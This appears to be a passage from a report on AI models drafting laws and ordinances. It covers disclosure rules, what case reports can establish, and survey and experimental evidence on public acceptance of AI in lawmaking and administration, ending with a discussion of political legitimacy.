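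The Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, said that an AI tool had given a member incorrect legal advice and that the Parliament's lawyers had needed two days to prove it wrong. Most errors are probably quicker to check, but even a quick check takes much longer than generating the text.

Chiocchetti said the administration would soon propose new guidelines. They would require people to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools, and check all work before it leaves the office. To bind members, the Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure. The change would need to go through its constitutional affairs committee, so members would have a say in whether they must disclose their own use of AI. The Parliament is also building its own AI platform for sensitive work.

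Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to work well, as the Porto Alegre case shows. Rosário expected to lose the vote if he disclosed his use of AI, and a member who labels an amendment puts it at a disadvantage beside unlabelled ones. A binding rule would reduce this problem by applying to everyone, although a parliament could rarely prove a breach. Even the program that Suvanto and colleagues built, which made few mistakes on whole texts, gives only statistical grounds for suspecting AI use.

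A disclosure rule should also require more than the label "AI". If nearly half of legislative staff use these tools, that label could soon appear on most documents, and readers would ignore it. Sponsors could instead list the provisions that the model added without being asked. In Porto Alegre, such a list might have started with the 30-day deadline, and a committee could have asked the water department whether it was realistic. Sponsors could leave provisions out, but a false list would be easier to criticise later than a vague label.

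### What case reports can and cannot establish

One reliable case report is enough to prove that something is possible. The ordinance in Porto Alegre proves that a council can pass an AI-written law without knowing it, and the invented laws in Brussels prove that false citations can reach a parliament. Reports can also show how quickly a model writes and, if they give dates, how much of the total time that saves.

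Publicly known cases of AI drafting are a poor guide to how often it is used or goes wrong. Suppose members table 1,000 AI-written amendments in a year and the press reports 20 that cite laws that don't exist. The error rate is 2% if lawyers checked every amendment, but it could be nearer 40% if they checked only 50. The cases that become public are also unusual, because politicians announce AI-written bills to get attention and officials complain about drafts that caused trouble. A clerk who used a model to write a good parking rule, checked it and told no one would not be counted.

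Case reports also lack the draft that a person would have written instead. Missouri's copied bill, which cited the wrong federal statute, shows that people make citation errors without AI. Showing that a model made drafting worse would require a comparison with similar drafts by people who had the same time and resources. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to Transformer that researchers could give the same draft legislation to trained people and to models, then compare the errors each finds. This would be fairly cheap and could begin with old bills whose errors are already known.

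Local fit would take longer to test, because much of it appears only once people live under a rule. A group of towns that need similar ordinances could split at random, with half starting from a model's draft and half from a clerk's. Every council would be free to change its draft. Two years later, researchers who didn't know which town had used which draft could compare complaints, fines, court challenges and amendments, and ask residents whether they follow the rule. They would also need to know how many hours each council spent on its draft, since a model's draft might do better only because it gave the clerk time to call the people the rule would affect.

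## What surveys say about public acceptance

Residents may object to an ordinance because an AI model drafted it, even if they like its content. Surveys are the main evidence on how common this objection is, but few cover drafting. Most cover either lawmaking, where AI helps or replaces politicians, or administration, where AI applies existing rules in places such as tax offices.

### AI in the British and Japanese parliaments

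*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports an online survey conducted in Britain and Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated how far they would support two uses of AI in politics over the next few years: "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Answers ran from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). The table shows the average answers of 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan.

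| | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports parliamentarians | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots decide for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |
| Difference | 0.72 | 0.27 |

All four averages are below 3, the middle of the scale. In Britain, almost half of the respondents gave the lowest score to AI that assists, and nearly four in five gave it to AI that decides. Pickering and colleagues conclude that the public would accept AI-assisted representation but not full delegation. Their figures support the claim about delegation better than the claim about assistance, because British respondents on average don't support either, though they object much less to assistance.

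The wording may have pushed the answers in both directions. "Better decisions" assumes that the AI helps, while "robots" suggests a machine replacing a minister. Neither statement covers a model that writes a bill for members to vote on. The analysis also left out people who skipped a question or answered "Don't know", who made up about a quarter of the British sample and a fifth of the Japanese one, so opinion may be less settled than the averages suggest.

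Older people and women were generally more sceptical. In Japan, a 70-year-old would score roughly 0.4 lower than an otherwise similar 30-year-old. In Britain, age was clearly related only to support for AI that makes decisions. British women scored 0.33 lower than men on support for AI that assists, but the gap shrank to 0.12 once the analysis accounted for people's general feelings about AI. In Japan, the gap between women and men shrank only from 0.22 to 0.18.

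People who trusted their government were more favourable to AI that assists. Each extra point on a seven-point trust scale was associated with 0.10 more support in Britain and 0.08 more in Japan. In Japan, but not in Britain, people who trusted their government were also more favourable to AI that decides. British graduates were more favourable than other Britons to AI that assists and less favourable to AI that decides, so they seem to distinguish more sharply between the two.

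General attitudes to AI predicted the answers best. Including three questions about fear of AI, its benefits and its personal usefulness raised the explained share of variation in British support for AI assistance from 10% to 27%. The overlap between the questions makes this result less informative, because someone who agrees that AI has many benefits has already partly answered whether it would help parliament.

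Political orientation had no consistent effect. In Britain, people on the right were more favourable to both uses, while in Japan the study found no clear link. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (2024) reports the opposite of the British pattern among 703 Jewish Israelis surveyed in April 2023, with the left more favourable. Israel then had a right-wing government whose plan to weaken the courts had set off mass protests, while Britain had a Labour government when its survey was done in November 2024. People may be readier to accept AI when they dislike the politicians it would advise or replace. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, though, because Britons who distrust their government are less keen on AI assistance.

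### The same budget from politicians or an algorithm

An experiment can show more than a survey about why people object. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, recruited 572 people from a German volunteer panel in April 2019. Everyone saw the same chart of how the European Union's annual budget of 160 billion euros was divided, and read a short text about the budget that differed only in its last part. One group read that EU politicians decided the budget, another that an algorithm decided it, and the third that an algorithm proposed it and politicians then passed it. The text described the two arrangements with an algorithm as hypothetical.

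Participants then rated input, throughput and output legitimacy on five-point scales. For input, they said whether people like them could influence the decision. For throughput, they judged whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output, they rated separately whether the EU would achieve its goals, such as better environmental protection, and whether they accepted the decision. The table shows how the ratings differed from those of the group that read about politicians alone.

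| | Algorithm decides | Algorithm proposes, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput | −0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Output: goals achieved | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Output: decision accepted | −0.35 | +0.03 (not significant) |

Starke and Lünich had expected people to rate the algorithm higher than politicians on output. People rated it lower, although the budget was identical, so their view of who decided affected how good they thought the result was.

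The arrangement in which politicians pass an algorithm's proposal is closest to AI drafting. Participants rated its process about as fair as the present one and its result about as good, but they felt that citizens had less influence. The rating for citizens' influence was already low, at 1.90 out of 5, when only politicians decided. People might feel they had more influence to lose in a town where they can stop a councillor in the street. The groups had only about 200 members each, so the experiment could have missed small differences in how people rated the fairness of the process and the quality of the result.

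This evidence predates ChatGPT by more than three years. The participants probably imagined a program that calculates budgets, and few would have seen a machine write a readable paragraph of law. They were also volunteers from one country, and 59% had a university-level education.

More recent work partly confirms the results. British and Japanese respondents in 2024 also preferred AI that assists to AI that decides, but that survey didn't measure the three kinds of legitimacy separately. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) reports that early research found a marked aversion to algorithms, whereas later studies found that attitudes depend on context and system design. It cites a 2026 study which found that public decisions seem fairer when they come with reasons. A council could therefore expect a better reception for a draft if somebody can explain its provisions,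 provided the councillors actually hold the reasons given.

### Faster offices and a sense of lost control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) studied the use of AI in administration. They showed 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of how an imagined government handles tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. In some descriptions, officials did the work. In others, an AI system did it faster and more cheaply. Three further versions described the same benefits but each added a different problem: the government had lost the staff who could replace the system, people could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

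When the description mentioned only benefits, average trust in government was 3.71 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.21 when officials did the work. But the feeling of having lost control over government also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50. Reading about any one of the three problems raised that feeling to about 5.4 and lowered trust below the level for human officials, even though the text still mentioned the benefits. Between 66% and 71% of these readers wanted the state to use less AI.

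The rise in trust may have little to do with AI. The version with human officials described tedious checks and late refunds, and one of the two statements used to measure trust was that the government makes "quick and good decisions". An office that hired more staff and paid refunds sooner might have gained as much trust. The loss of control is harder to explain this way, because people felt it even when the text described no fault in the system. However, one of the statements used to measure it included the phrase "anonymous forces", which fits a machine better than a tax official, whatever else people think of the machine.

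The texts also described the problems in strong language. One text about tax ended with progress turning into "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The results show how people react to a description of AI going wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how people would react to an ordinary system with some of the same weaknesses.

Safeguards seem to increase acceptance. Pickering and colleagues cite a 2023 British experiment on permit applications, in which people were more willing to accept AI if it was accurate and transparent and they could appeal. They were less willing if private companies were involved. These findings also concern administration rather than lawmaking. A council can also let residents propose changes to a draft law before it becomes binding, but none of these experiments tested that safeguard.

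### Experience and information

Many technology experts expect people to accept AI in government once they are used to it elsewhere. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this idea with more than 1,500 American workers. The workers believed they were doing ordinary paid tasks online. An algorithm hired some of them and assigned their tasks, while a human manager did this for the rest. By luck, some got a task that paid $3 and others got one that paid $1.

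The workers classified short comments by experts. Depending on the group, the comments were about the benefits of AI, its risks, or the fashion industry. Several days later, the workers answered a survey that appeared to come from a different employer. It asked about using AI in areas such as policing and welfare, so this study also concerns administration more than lawmaking.

Having an algorithm as a manager affected how satisfied people were and how well they worked, but not what they thought of AI in public policy, regardless of whether the algorithm had treated them well. Reading comments about AI did change people's views, even when the comments contradicted what they had believed before. Sceptics became more favourable after they read that AI can make decisions more accurate and consistent, and readers who learned about risks such as racial bias became less favourable.

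One short job is not much experience, however. A bar owner who has paid fines for three years under an AI-drafted ordinance might well connect that experience with her opinion of AI in government. The study also measured the effect of information over days, and paid workers who must classify a comment read it more carefully than most people read the news. Even so, attitudes that change after a few minutes' reading may depend heavily on what people heard most recently. If the first AI-drafted rule in the news cites a nonexistent law, support could fall everywhere, including in towns whose drafts were sound.

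### A bill with a different author's name

The most direct test would show everyone the same bill and vary only who they think wrote it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The EU budget study comes close because the budget stayed the same. However, participants saw a spending chart rather than a legal text, and the arrangements differed in who made the decision as well as who prepared it.

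*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) varied the stated author of policy messages while keeping the text the same. About 1,600 Americans read a message on one of four policies, such as importing medicines or paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages changed people's support for the policies by almost ten percentage points on average, and the AI label did not make them less persuasive.

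This does not contradict the EU experiment. People can judge an argument for paying college athletes on its merits, whoever wrote it, and remain free to reject it. They can't reject a budget in the same way once it is in force, so they have more reason to care who decided on it. A bill before a vote is somewhere between the two, because it is still a proposal but will bind people if it passes.

The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments by Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch on another part of a legislator's work, answering letters. They compared standard replies with replies written by people, by people with AI support, and by AI with different amounts of human oversight. The GovLab concludes that AI can increase constituents' trust because it makes personal, responsive answers easier to write. But personal and standard replies are worded differently, so constituents may simply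 be responding to the better letter.

The seaside town could run the missing experiment. It could show each resident one of four versions of the ordinance, each setting a limit of 10 p.m. or midnight and naming either the clerk or a model as the author. If 70% approved of the midnight limit and 35% of the 10 p.m. limit, whoever the author was, residents would be judging the hours. If support for both limits fell by 15 points when the author was a model, they would also be judging the author. The town should tell participants afterwards who really wrote the text. Because people can't object to something they don't know about, the experiment would not show how residents react to politicians who use models without disclosing it.

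### Countries missing from the surveys

The people in these studies live in Britain, Japan, Germany, Israel and the United States. No survey of attitudes to AI in lawmaking seems to cover a poorer country or one without free elections. This is a serious gap, because the best-known AI-drafted ordinance comes from Brazil, and one of the most ambitious government programmes is in the United Arab Emirates.

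Survey results from rich democracies may not apply elsewhere. An Israeli study cites 2023 research finding that people in countries with more corruption were more supportive of AI in decision-making. Someone who has to bribe an official for a building permit might reasonably prefer a machine that can't demand a bribe. High support in such a country would then reflect people's views of officials more than their views of AI, and it might disappear if the officials turned out to control the system.

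Researchers can run experiments outside rich democracies on how people judge laws. In one experiment about laws on domestic violence, people in Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia considered a decision more legitimate if women had taken part in making it and if it favoured women. The same design could separate people's views of an AI model from their views of the law it drafted.

### Acceptance and justified authority

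People answering survey questions about AI in politics usually have to imagine the system. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) lists "Allowing AI to draft new political policies" among possible uses. The item doesn't specify whether a minister would rewrite the draft or sign it unread, although another item specifies that AI would set criminal sentences "without human review". Two respondents who give the same answer about policy drafting may therefore have different arrangements in mind.

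A survey that finds support for AI "with human oversight" measures support for oversight as people picture it. Many people probably picture someone checking the draft properly, which a busy office may not do. In Poland, according to the Israeli study, officials who were supposed to review an AI system's recommendations on how to allocate resources for employment questioned fewer than 1% of them, though some of the recommendations may have needed no correction.

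Approval can also depend on whether people like the result. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which he and two colleagues had participants earn money through a tedious task and then pay 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations from a list of ten. Participants could pay to have a say in the choice instead of leaving it to chance. They paid more, and evaded less tax, when their votes had more influence. Most also believed, correctly, that others would choose organisations they too found acceptable. Engel and his colleagues concluded that people wanted a say mainly to get the result they liked, rather than for the sake of taking part. Residents who approve of a model's draft with a midnight limit may likewise be approving of the limit, and could turn against machine drafting if the next ordinance bans their terrace heaters.

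Even a perfect survey could not show whether a council has the right to impose a rule that a model drafted. Engel distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. A rule is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people regard it as legitimate, which researchers can measure. It is legitimate in the prescriptive sense if people have a duty to obey it, which takes an argument to establish.

Philosophers disagree about how much public acceptance matters to political authority. John Locke held that authority rests on people's actual consent, so what they accept matters directly. But a thousand respondents can't consent for a whole country, and telling a pollster that AI might help parliament is not consent to any particular law. John Rawls asked what people could reasonably agree to, and Joseph Raz asked whether an authority serves the people it governs. A majority in a survey can be wrong about either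 question.

People can therefore accept a drafting system that lacks justified authority, or reject the use of one by a body that has it. A government could raise support for its system by publicising only the benefits, much as the favourable comments did in Margalit and Raviv's study, without making the system any more accountable. Such publicity seems unlikely to give the government a better right to rule. Residents might also reject a careful draft that their representatives had debated and amended, only because they had heard that a chatbot wrote the first version. Their objection would not by itself cancel the council's authority.

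Acceptance in a survey falls short of democratic endorsement, since people who tick "support" usually haven't seen the text and can't amend it. Acceptance still matters for a rule that depends on neighbours' cooperation. If most residents say they would ignore a noise limit because a model wrote it, the council should expect trouble enforcing it, even if it thinks their reason is weak.
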